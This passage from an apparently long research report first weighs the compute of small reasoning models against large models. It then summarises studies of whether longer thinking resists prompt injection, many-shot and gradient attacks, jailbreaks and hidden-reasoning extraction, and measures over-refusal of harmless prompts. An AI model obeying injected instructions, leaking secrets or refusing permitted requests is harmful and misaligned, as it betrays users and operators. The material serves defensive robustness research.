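| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion (37 billion active) | Single chain | 97.3 | 79.8 |

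The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both MATH and AIME24, but by only two problems on AIME24. The 1-billion-parameter model in the paper's title beat the 405-billion-parameter model by four problems out of 500 on MATH but lost on AIME24, where it solved three problems and the larger model solved seven.

Liu and colleagues also compare total FLOPs, and report that using small models cut the total by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Their totals are 1.62 × 10²³ for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 3.65 × 10²⁵ for the 405-billion one, a factor of 225, and 7.56 × 10²³ for the distilled Qwen model and 5.96 × 10²⁵ for R1, a factor of 79. Pretraining makes up more than 99.999% of every total, because the inference figures seem to cover only the test itself. The totals therefore reflect pretraining compute and don't show which model would use less over a real deployment.

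The inference figures also appear to leave out the verifier. The 3-billion-parameter model's 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs would pay for about 51 million tokens. Over 500 problems with 256 attempts each, that is 400 tokens per attempt, a plausible length for the model's own solutions with nothing left over for a verifier. For R1, they count all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion that are active for each token. Correcting either problem reverses the comparison of inference compute:

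| Comparison | Small model's inference | Large model's inference | Small as a multiple of large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 billion and 405 billion, as published | 3.07 × 10¹⁷ | 4.25 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 |
| The same, if a 7-billion-parameter verifier reads every token once | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4.25 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 |
| Distilled Qwen 7 billion and R1, as published | 8.15 × 10¹⁷ | 4.03 × 10¹⁸ | 0.2 |
| The same, with R1's active parameters only | 8.15 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 |

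Using active parameters also reduces the gap in pretraining compute between R1 and the distilled model from a factor of 79 to about 4. If the teacher's pretraining were counted too, the distilled model's total would exceed R1's. The scores still show that a small model can match a much larger one with enough search, but not that it can do so at equal inference compute.

Some of the ability may also come from the verifier. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.8 on MATH with a single chain, 88.0 with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 91.0 with a 72-billion-parameter one. A system that needs a 72-billion-parameter verifier isn't small. Verifiers also worked poorly with some models whose answers differed from those in the verifiers' training data, and step-by-step search could then do worse than a simple majority vote. With the same nominal number of attempts, using one verifier produced almost twice as many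 tokens as using another, so equal attempts don't guarantee equal compute.

Search helped weak models most, raising the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 31.6 to 76.4 on MATH but the 72-billion-parameter one only from 83.8 to 91.8. On AIME24, however, training a model to write long chains helped much more than searching over ordinary solutions. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.3 with a single chain, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B reached only 36.7 even with the 72-billion-parameter verifier.

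### Matching training compute as well

Snell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues took their models as given, but Roberts and colleagues also compared ways of training models, with separate budgets for training and inference. They used 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 they trained themselves for much longer than usual. The eight tasks included predicting the last word of a passage, school science questions, and simple synthetic tests of knowledge and reasoning.

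For the direct comparison, every model had 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs for each token position at inference. That allows about 27 attempts from a model with 37 million parameters, two from one with 455 million, and one from one with 901 million. The best small model, trained for longer than usual, beat the best conventionally trained one on all eight tasks:

| Task | Best small model, trained for longer | Best conventional model |
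|---|---|---|
| Predicting a passage's last word | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| OpenBookQA science questions | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |

These percentages are pass@k scores, which count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. They suit tasks such as programming, where a test can often identify a working solution. A user who sees only one answer would benefit much less. If every simple reasoning question were equally hard, a 57.9% chance of success over 27 attempts would mean about a 3% chance on each attempt, compared with 18.4% for the larger model. The single-attempt figure would be higher if some questions were much easier than others, but it can't be calculated from pass@k alone.

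Small models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of the tasks. With one fine-tuning method, they led 66.8% to 57.6% on a set of science questions. Roberts and colleagues still recommend somewhat less extreme training ratios for models that will be fine-tuned, because heavily trained models are harder to fine-tune.

All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and several scores were close to zero. The method tests repeated attempts, not longer chains of thought. Because the models were matched on training compute, they also trained on very different amounts of text. By the 6ND rule, the 37-million-parameter model would have trained on about 115 billion tokens, and the 901-million-parameter model on fewer than 5 billion, or about five tokens per parameter. These results support training a small model for longer when a system can check many attempts, but they are weak evidence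 about a 4-billion-parameter model that writes one long chain.

### Single long chains

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* tested 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, with one response per question and no length limit except the model's context window. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were on or near the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on accuracy with the same compute or less. They got there by writing much longer chains of thought, and they often matched models with more than 30 billion parameters while using fewer FLOPs.

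Accuracy rose with compute and then levelled off. On the two easier mathematics benchmarks, it levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOPs per question, which is about 300 times what either example model uses on one answer. It did so at higher compute on competition problems and graduate-level science. Extra thinking was least productive when models thought longest, since 97% of the models spent more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

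The study did not match the models on training compute or training methods. It compared older instruction-following models with recent reasoning models, so a small model's advantage over a large one may come from newer training instead of longer chains of thought. The results help operators see which finished models offer the most accuracy for their compute, but they can't isolate the effect of thinking length.

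#### Reasoning training against a larger ordinary model

Boizard and colleagues controlled for the training method. One teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on either the full reasoning or the plain answers, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The plain-answer version is ordinary instruction training. These are the average scores after training on 1.3 million general-purpose examples:

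| Student size | Open-ended mathematics, plain | Open-ended mathematics, reasoning | General multiple choice, plain | General multiple choice, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

In open-ended mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter plain-answer model. Reasoning outputs on open-ended tasks were about seven times as long as plain answers, so by the 2N rule the smaller model used roughly 1.5 times as much inference compute per answer. It also took 1.6 times as much compute to train. The larger model was therefore slightly more efficient.

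Reasoning used compute far less efficiently on multiple-choice questions, where its outputs were 10 to 15 times as long. On general multiple choice, a 7-billion-parameter plain-answer model used a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model and reached similar accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about code, models of the same two sizes performed similarly, but the reasoning model used ten times as much inference compute.

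Boizard and colleagues compared an open-ended test with a multiple-choice one in each of law, code and physics. Reasoning models were competitive at equal compute only on the open-ended tests, so the answer format mattered more than the subject. Reasoning models with at least 7 billion parameters reached the frontier on open-ended tasks, while smaller ones often wrote long chains that repeated the problem or followed dead ends. Cutting chains off at a length threshold didn't help, because the accuracy lost cancelled out the compute saved.

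The paper is inconsistent about whether larger reasoning models also reached the frontier for training compute. One passage says that no reasoning model matched a plain-answer model trained with equal compute, while another says that models with at least 7 billion parameters did. The gap narrowed as model size increased.

Training on mathematical reasoning alone could also damage other abilities in small models. On general open-ended questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 8.2 after this training, compared with 31.8 after training on plain answers to the same mathematics problems. At 14 billion parameters, the difference was only 1.6 points.

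For the example pair, these results favor the large model on multiple-choice questions and suggest a smaller gap on open-ended ones. The results come from distilled models, and Boizard and colleagues didn't test RL. They argue that distillation works better than RL at these sizes, citing DeepSeek's finding that a model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, while one trained with RL alone averaged 58.45. The main findings also held for a second pair of teacher and student families.

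### How much compute reasoning replaces

The experiments described so far compare scores at equal compute, but other researchers estimate how much of one type of compute would replace another at an equal score. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute for a non-reasoning model to match o1's score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of earlier GPT models, read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

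Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to o1's training compute, but the estimate of this ninefold gain ignores the extra tokens that o1 writes for every answer. It therefore doesn't show that o1 matched a more heavily trained model at equal total compute. The extra tokens can be a large omission. In Epoch AI's data, extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and its estimated gains over Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Longer thinking and reasoning training each contributed roughly half of the gain.

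Epoch AI describes its estimates as highly uncertain. They rest on few data points and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and they don't account for other improvements in training. The gain also depends on the task. On about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. They gained little on a test of creative writing or on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken.

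Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from RL and inference compute using OpenAI's charts for o1. Accuracy on AIME problems rises from about 20% to 80% as inference compute grows 100-fold, but only from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grows by the same factor. The RL line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord found a similar slope for RL in a later chart, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from the start of o1's curve to the end of o3's.

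Ord also cites two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in training. At that ratio, the small model in the example pair would need about 23 times as many tokens as the large model, or 11,300 instead of 500, to make up for an eightfold gap in pretraining. Equal compute per answer gives it only 4,000, which is too few, but equal lifetime compute over 10 billion answers would give it more than enough. This is only a rough illustration, because the ratio varies widely between tasks.

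Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the 10,000-fold figure. The original o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis, although a later version gives relative compute, and Ord's slopes come from a few points. A better RL algorithm could also change the ratio. In one comparison at much smaller scale, ScaleRL, the recipe from Khatri and colleagues, improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when RL was a small part of the training budget.

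Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But RL can also enable a model to do tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference. Ord similarly argues that much of RL's value comes from training models to use longer chains. A model with 10,000 times less RL might not be able to make good use of 100 times as many tokens, so the estimate doesn't justify skipping RL.

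These ratios also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with about 5 million. A ratio measured on o1 in 2024 could be far off for a model released in 2026.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A model can also do some reasoning inside its layers without writing it down, so a 500-token answer may involve more reasoning than its length suggests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured what models could do without a chain of thought. They found that this ability improved as pretraining made the base model better at predicting text (lower perplexity), and with some changes in architecture.

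A larger model generally predicts text better than a smaller one trained on the same amount of text. The large example model should therefore do more without writing out its reasoning, and it may need fewer thinking tokens partly because it can combine several steps into one. A small model can close some of that gap through longer pretraining. Epoch AI notes that reasoning within a single pass appears to be improving exponentially, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause.

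Training on a mixture of reasoning examples and plain answers can also shorten a model's answers while keeping some of the benefit of reasoning. Boizard and colleagues found that when reasoning examples made up 25–50% of the mixture, student models did substantially better at mathematics than those trained on plain answers alone, but still wrote short responses. Above 50%, the students wrote long chains of reasoning.

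A count of thinking tokens measures only written reasoning, so it can make a large model look as if it hardly reasons. A FLOP count also includes the computation inside the layers, provided the formula fits the architecture. The 2N rule, for example, would underestimate the compute of a model that passed each token through the same layers several times, because the repeated passes would add depth without adding parameters or written tokens.

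## Whether longer thinking makes a model harder to attack

In mathematics, a model can use extra thinking tokens to check its work. A model under attack could use them to work out which instructions come from its user and which from an attacker, or whether a rule forbids what the prompt asks. The experimental evidence for this is strongest when the prompt states a clear rule, and much weaker for requests where people could disagree about whether they are harmful. In some tests, attacks succeeded more often when the model thought longer.

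### OpenAI's tests of o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. They measured how often attacks succeeded as the model's thinking and the attacker's resources grew. To make the models think longer, they simply asked for more reasoning effort. They did no adversarial training (training on examples of attacks) for the test tasks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

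Most of the tasks had clear rules. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, which was 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In another task, the model answered a factual question from a web page containing planted instructions, and the attacker won if the model output a chosen word. On that task, human graders and the automatic grader always agreed about who won.

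The attacks on the mathematics tasks included many-shot attacks, which fill a long prompt with examples of the behavior the attacker wants. In another type, an automated attacker made up to 25 attempts, revising its approach after each failure. Gradient-based attacks were the least realistic because they require access to the model's internals.

Longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length their success rate fell toward zero as the model's thinking increased. The success rate of prompt injection on the web-page task fell to zero in most settings. Extra thinking also helped against nearly all the gradient-based attacks, though the strongest still worked well at the highest thinking levels tested. In one successful gradient-based attack, the model solved the problem correctly in its written reasoning and concluded that it should ignore the marked passage, but still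 gave the wrong answer, 42.

#### Misuse requests

Extra thinking helped much less against attacks meant to extract harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with questions from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original questions and up to 25% of the time on rephrased versions, with no clear improvement from longer thinking. The automated attacker, which could reword requests freely, succeeded within a few attempts at every thinking level.

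Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous policies. Once an attacker removes the harmful purpose from a request, OpenAI's policies may allow the model to answer what remains. The benchmark's grader still compares the answer with the original request and may count it as a success for the attacker. The paper gives sample responses as evidence, but doesn't report how many of the attacker's successes the policies would have allowed. It is therefore still possible that longer thinking does little to help a model recognize a disguised harmful request.

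Results were better against a fixed set of attacks. The team applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 misuse questions and averaged the worst tenth of the responses to each question, which approximates an attacker who knows what works best. Robustness on this measure rose almost steadily with thinking. Extra thinking may therefore help more against a fixed jailbreak than against an attacker who can keep rewording a request until it becomes borderline.

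The paper lists four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, a rule must cover the case, the model must have access to that rule, and it must apply the rule correctly to an unfamiliar prompt. Zaremba and colleagues argue that their results concern only the last condition. In the mathematics tasks, the prompt marked the untrusted passage and stated the rule, so the model only had to apply it. With a disguised misuse request, there may also be no rule that covers the case, which more thinking can't fix, or the model may not have access to the rule.

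#### The test with human attackers

Forty red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tried to get o1-preview to produce erotic or extremist content, or to help with illicit behavior or self-harm. They tested the model at five thinking levels without knowing which level they faced. The team collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried each prompt at the other four.

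| Requested thinking level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The chance that an attempt would succeed fell from about 9% at the lowest level to 4% at the highest, with no trend across the three middle levels. If every attempt at a given level had the same independent chance of success, 20 successes would give the average number of attempts per success a standard error of about 2 at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is therefore probably real, but the test was too small to rank the levels between them.

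The fall in the success rate of transferred attacks, from 36% to 19%, is harder to interpret because each thinking level was tested on a somewhat different set of 80 prompts. The prompts used at the lowest level had all succeeded against longer thinking, while those used at the highest level had all succeeded against shorter thinking. If prompts that succeed against longer thinking are stronger in general, the choice of prompts explains part of the fall.

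### What the compute axis measures

Longer thinking sometimes made attacks more successful at first. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, many-shot attacks failed at the lowest amounts of thinking. Their success rate rose as thinking increased, then fell toward zero. Zaremba and colleagues believe that a model with very little compute can't fully follow the pattern in the attacker's examples, which requires solving the problem and then multiplying the answer.

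A low attack success rate can therefore reflect inability instead of resistance, especially in small models. The results also depend on which thinking levels a study includes. If it tests only two short budgets, attack success might rise from one to the other, making it look as if thinking makes a model less safe, while a wider range would show the opposite.

The compute axes in the paper's plots are logarithmic but have no units. The plots show that attack success falls as compute increases, but not how many tokens that takes or whether they cover a range close to the example pair's 500 to 4,000 tokens. As with other closed models, even token counts couldn't be converted to FLOPs.

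The compute axis also varies between plots. Most plots use the compute the model actually spent, but the red-teaming results use the level the researchers requested, and one set of plots uses the compute expected at each requested level. Plotting against actual compute has the same weakness as sorting responses by length, because differences between prompts can look like effects of thinking.

The plots for the automated attacker are also hard to interpret, because they measure compute over a whole series of attempts, which ends at the first success. If they use the total for the series, a model that resists for longer will use more compute because it faces more attempts. Attack success would then appear to fall as compute rises, even if thinking had no effect.

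Although requesting more thinking made the model safer on average, Zaremba and colleagues found that at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most thinking than on responses with a median amount. They describe these long chains as unproductive loops, and warn that attackers could try to cause them, which they call "nerd sniping". The result doesn't show that the extra thinking did harm, because a confusing prompt could both lengthen the model's thinking and make it fail.

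An attacker can also try to make the model think less. Such attacks worked well against o1-mini, considerably shortening its thinking, but less well against o1-preview. A high effort setting therefore doesn't guarantee long thinking under attack, and a study should log the length of attacked responses separately from ordinary ones. Defenders can use a monitor to flag unusually short thinking. Most of the other attacks left the amount of thinking roughly unchanged.

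### Open models with an enforced budget

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled thinking length more directly. (They are a different group from the Wu, Sun and colleagues of *Inference Scaling Laws*.) They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families, including two with extra safety training. The paper's stated range is 7 to 32 billion parameters, although the smallest model it lists has 8 billion. They used budget forcing, which ends the chain of thought at a set limit and prompts the model to continue if it tries to stop early. The number of thinking tokens is therefore close to the budget, unlike in the OpenAI study.

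They ran three tests at budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In prompt injection, the model had to ignore an unrelated instruction inside a document. In prompt extraction, it had to keep a secret that appeared in its instructions. In the third test, it had to refuse 450 plainly harmful requests from 45 categories. The table shows the share of cases the model handled safely, judged first by its final answer and then by its chain of thought.

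| Test | Rule stated in the prompt? | Final answer judged, 100 to 16,000 tokens | Chain of thought judged, 100 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | Yes | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | No | Qwen3-8B: steady at about 70% | Reasoning models: down by 20–40% |

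When only the final answer counts, Wu and colleagues' results resemble OpenAI's. Models generally resisted injection and extraction better with more thinking, but their refusal of harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, so further reasoning gives the model little guidance. They attribute the gains against injection and extraction mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the document or reveal secrets.

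These explanations are hard to separate because the injection and extraction tests had both a clear rule and a prompt that stated it, while the harmful-request test had neither. OpenAI's mathematics and misuse tasks differed in the same two ways. Researchers could separate the explanations by adding a written policy to the harmful-request prompts and checking whether longer thinking then helped. The refusal rate would also stay flat if early tokens largely determined whether a model refused.

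Measuring from the lowest budget may exaggerate the gains. After 100 tokens, a model trained to think for thousands is probably still restating the question, and budget forcing then makes it answer immediately. Some of QwQ-32B's improvement may therefore come from no longer being cut off so early. For an operator, it is more useful to compare the length at which a model stops on its own with a longer one.

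### When an attacker can read the reasoning

The last column of the table shows the opposite trend. When Wu and colleagues judged the chain of thought, models became less safe as it grew longer. They explain this with a short probability argument. Let E_L be the event that at least one of the first L tokens in the chain is "malicious", such as part of a secret. Any chain that contains such a token in its first 1,000 positions also contains one in its first 2,000, so the probability of E_L can't fall as L grows. If each token carries a risk of at least p, whatever came before it, then

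Pr(E_L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

and the probability approaches 1 as the chain gets longer.

The first part of the argument is sound, but it means the trend is partly due to how failure is measured. If one bad token is enough to fail a chain, the score can only get worse as the chain grows. This measure may also fail a model that behaves well, because a chain that mentions the secret while deciding not to reveal it contains the same tokens as a chain that leads to a leak.

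The second part requires a risk per token that never drops below some fixed level. A roughly constant risk would meet that requirement, but it fits the reported figures poorly. About 90% of R1-Qwen-14B's chains were safe at 100 tokens on the injection test, which implies a risk of about 0.1% per token. At that rate, only about one chain in 20 million would have been safe at 16,000 tokens. The reported share was below 20%. If it was close to 20%, the average risk per token after the first 100 tokens was only about a tenth of the initial risk.

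The risk could fall because the model settles on a safe course and stops considering the attacker's instruction, or because the most effective attacks work early, so the remaining chains mostly have less dangerous prompts. Either way, the probability of exposure may level off well below 1. Longer visible reasoning still gives an attacker more to read, but the formula can't show how much more.

Wu and colleagues point out that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or action, so a passing mention of the injected instruction in the reasoning does little harm. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. With harmful requests, the reasoning may contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal.

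Whether longer thinking makes a model harder to attack also depends on who can see its reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, and Wu and colleagues cite xAI's Grok as a commercial service that exposed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commonly hidden the raw reasoning from users. A study that compares a small open model with a large closed one should therefore score everything each model's users can see, or it could miss harmful content in the small model's long reasoning.

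Hiding the chain doesn't protect a model that can act while it thinks, because an unsafe tool call, unlike a secret mentioned in the chain, has an effect as soon as the model makes it. Wu and colleagues simulated this ability by telling models that they could call tools while reasoning, then tested whether injected instructions caused unsafe calls. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, so this is only preliminary evidence about commercial agents that have it.

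Attackers may also extract a model's hidden chain of thought. Wu and colleagues cite a red-teaming competition in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Success was rare, but it shows that system designers can't assume secrets in hidden reasoning are safe.

### Does thinking help robust models more?

Longer thinking might also help some models more than others because of their training. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra inference compute adds more robustness when the training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model uses its thinking to apply a protective rule, which works only if it still correctly recognizes what the attacked input contains. Adversarial training should therefore both improve robustness directly and make thinking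 at inference more useful.

They started from a weak result in the OpenAI study. Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using photographs with small changes designed to make models misidentify them. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and 39% at the highest level of thinking, compared with near-zero rates on many text tasks.

McDonald and colleagues compared three vision-language models from the LLaVA family: one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. They attacked the models using full access to the models' internals and counted the optimization steps needed to force a wrong answer. The extra compute came from repeating a protective instruction up to five times in the prompt, not from longer thinking.

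| Adversarial training | Steps to succeed, no protective instruction | Steps to succeed, instruction repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained the most, in both absolute and relative terms. When McDonald and colleagues limited the attacker to smaller changes in the image, the lightly trained model also clearly benefited, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes leave the image closer to what the model saw in training.

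A second experiment tested written reasoning on 200 altered photographs. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points (13 photographs) in the model with no adversarial training, 9.5 points (19) in the lightly trained one and 11 points (22) in the extensively trained one. Only the last two gains passed the paper's threshold for statistical significance, but the photograph counts show that the difference between the models is smaller than the significance results alone suggest. The test compared each model's accuracy with and without the chain of thought, and didn't check whether the gains differed between models.

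Size alone didn't produce the benefit. McDonald and colleagues tested two large models they had not made robust, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, on a version of the test with more answer choices. The models gained 0.5 and 5 points, respectively, from a chain of thought, but neither gain was significant at the researchers' threshold.

The experiment closest to this report's question used budget forcing on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Thousands of thinking tokens significantly improved its accuracy on altered photographs only after the researchers had trained its image encoder to resist such changes. But versions that started out more robust didn't always gain more from extra thinking. It helped less in some versions whose training had put more weight on altered images at the expense of accuracy on ordinary ones. McDonald and colleagues suggest that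 training had already produced most of the available improvement.

None of these experiments tested text jailbreaks, and the mechanism may not apply to them. Altering a photograph can prevent a model from recognizing what it shows, but a model can usually still read a jailbreak written in ordinary language, so it is more likely to have trouble deciding which rule applies than understanding the input. A direct test would give copies of one language model different amounts of adversarial training and measure each copy's resistance to jailbreaks at several thinking lengths. If the hypothesis held for text, two developers' models of the same size, using the same compute, could respond differently to extra thinking because of their safety training.

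### Thinking on and off in 2026 system cards

Developers have begun to publish comparisons of their commercial models with thinking on and off. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic notes that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, and that it saw no such reversal in its other prompt-injection tests of Opus 4.6. It was still investigating the cause, but had no access to the test scenarios or the model's responses, which limited what it could learn.

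However, the same document reports reversals for two older models, which were easier to attack with longer thinking. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports further gains and reversals for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The table gives the share of individual attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards. The attackers differ between the two documents, so figures are comparable only within a row.

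| Environment | Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, February | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 31.6% |
| Computer use, February | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 35.4% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| Browser use, February | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 0.49% |
| | Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 5.06% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 16.23% |
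| Coding, September, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use, September | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Attacks succeeded less often with thinking in nine of the 15 comparisons and more often in five. In the remaining one, no attacks succeeded with or without thinking. The direction of the effect isn't consistent even for a single model. Thinking helped Sonnet 4.5 in coding but more than doubled the attack success rate against it in computer use. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with thinking against the earlier coding attacker and much better against the stronger one.

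Some of the differences are less reliable than the number of attempts suggests, because the attempts covered few scenarios. The September computer-use test had 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. All five successful attempts against Opus 5 with thinking came from one scenario, while the 100 successes without thinking came from four. The February percentages are also consistent with 14 scenarios. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios with thinking and 85.7% without, which would be a difference of one scenario.

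*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports similarly mixed results for computer use. Attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 0.43% of single attempts with extended thinking and 0.39% without. Against Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded in 12.0% with extended thinking and 14.4% without.

The September coding results for Opus 5 are also harder to interpret because Anthropic's safety filters can redirect requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, they redirected 57% of the Opus 5 requests that received a valid response, so the small gain from thinking comes from a mixture of two models. Sonnet 5 had no redirected requests in that test, which makes its small reversal easier to interpret, although the difference is only about 24 successes against 12 in 8,000 attempts.

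Anthropic also disclosed an error in earlier comparisons for its Claude 5 models. The models were thinking in Gray Swan tests labeled "without thinking" because the default setting had changed. The September figures correct this. Other evaluators can avoid the same mistake by checking that responses labeled as non-thinking contain no thinking tokens.

Even the corrected comparisons have only two points each, and the tables don't give the number of thinking tokens, so they can't show how attack success changes with compute or whether it rises before it falls. Some newer models can't be compared with thinking on and off at all. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 only with thinking on because its API doesn't let users turn thinking off. For such models, researchers would have to compare effort levels and record the tokens used at each.

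## Whether longer thinking changes what a model refuses

Most of the tests in the previous section counted only successful attacks. To tell whether longer thinking helps a model recognize harm or only makes it more cautious, researchers also have to count the harmless requests it refuses.

### Two error rates

Ri and colleagues measured both rates on the same prompts for four open reasoning models. The last column of the table combines them.

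| Model | Complies with harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.08 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion) | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.29 |

The ranking on one measure is the exact reverse of the ranking on the other. On harmful prompts alone, gpt-oss-20b looks safest, and on harmless ones it looks least useful. J is Youden's index, a standard way to combine two error rates:

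J = 1 − (attack success rate) − (over-refusal rate)

A model that refused a random share p of requests would comply with 1 − p of the harmful ones and refuse p of the harmless ones, so its J would be zero for any p. A perfect model would score 1. Qwen3-8B did little better than chance by this measure. But Ri and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, the four models complied only 3–12% of the time.

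J has a weakness, because it depends on how readily a model refuses as well as on how well it judges harmfulness. Two models might rank prompts by harmfulness equally well, but if one refuses only the 5% it ranks most harmful and the other refuses half, their J scores will differ. A fall in both error rates is stronger evidence of better judgment, because refusing more or less often can't by itself lower both. Reporting both rates lets readers check for this.

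### The case for thinking

A chain of thought lets a model work out what a user wants and whether a rule forbids it. OpenAI built on this idea in 2024 with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Ri and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of the belief that reasoning can improve safety, just as it improves performance in mathematics.

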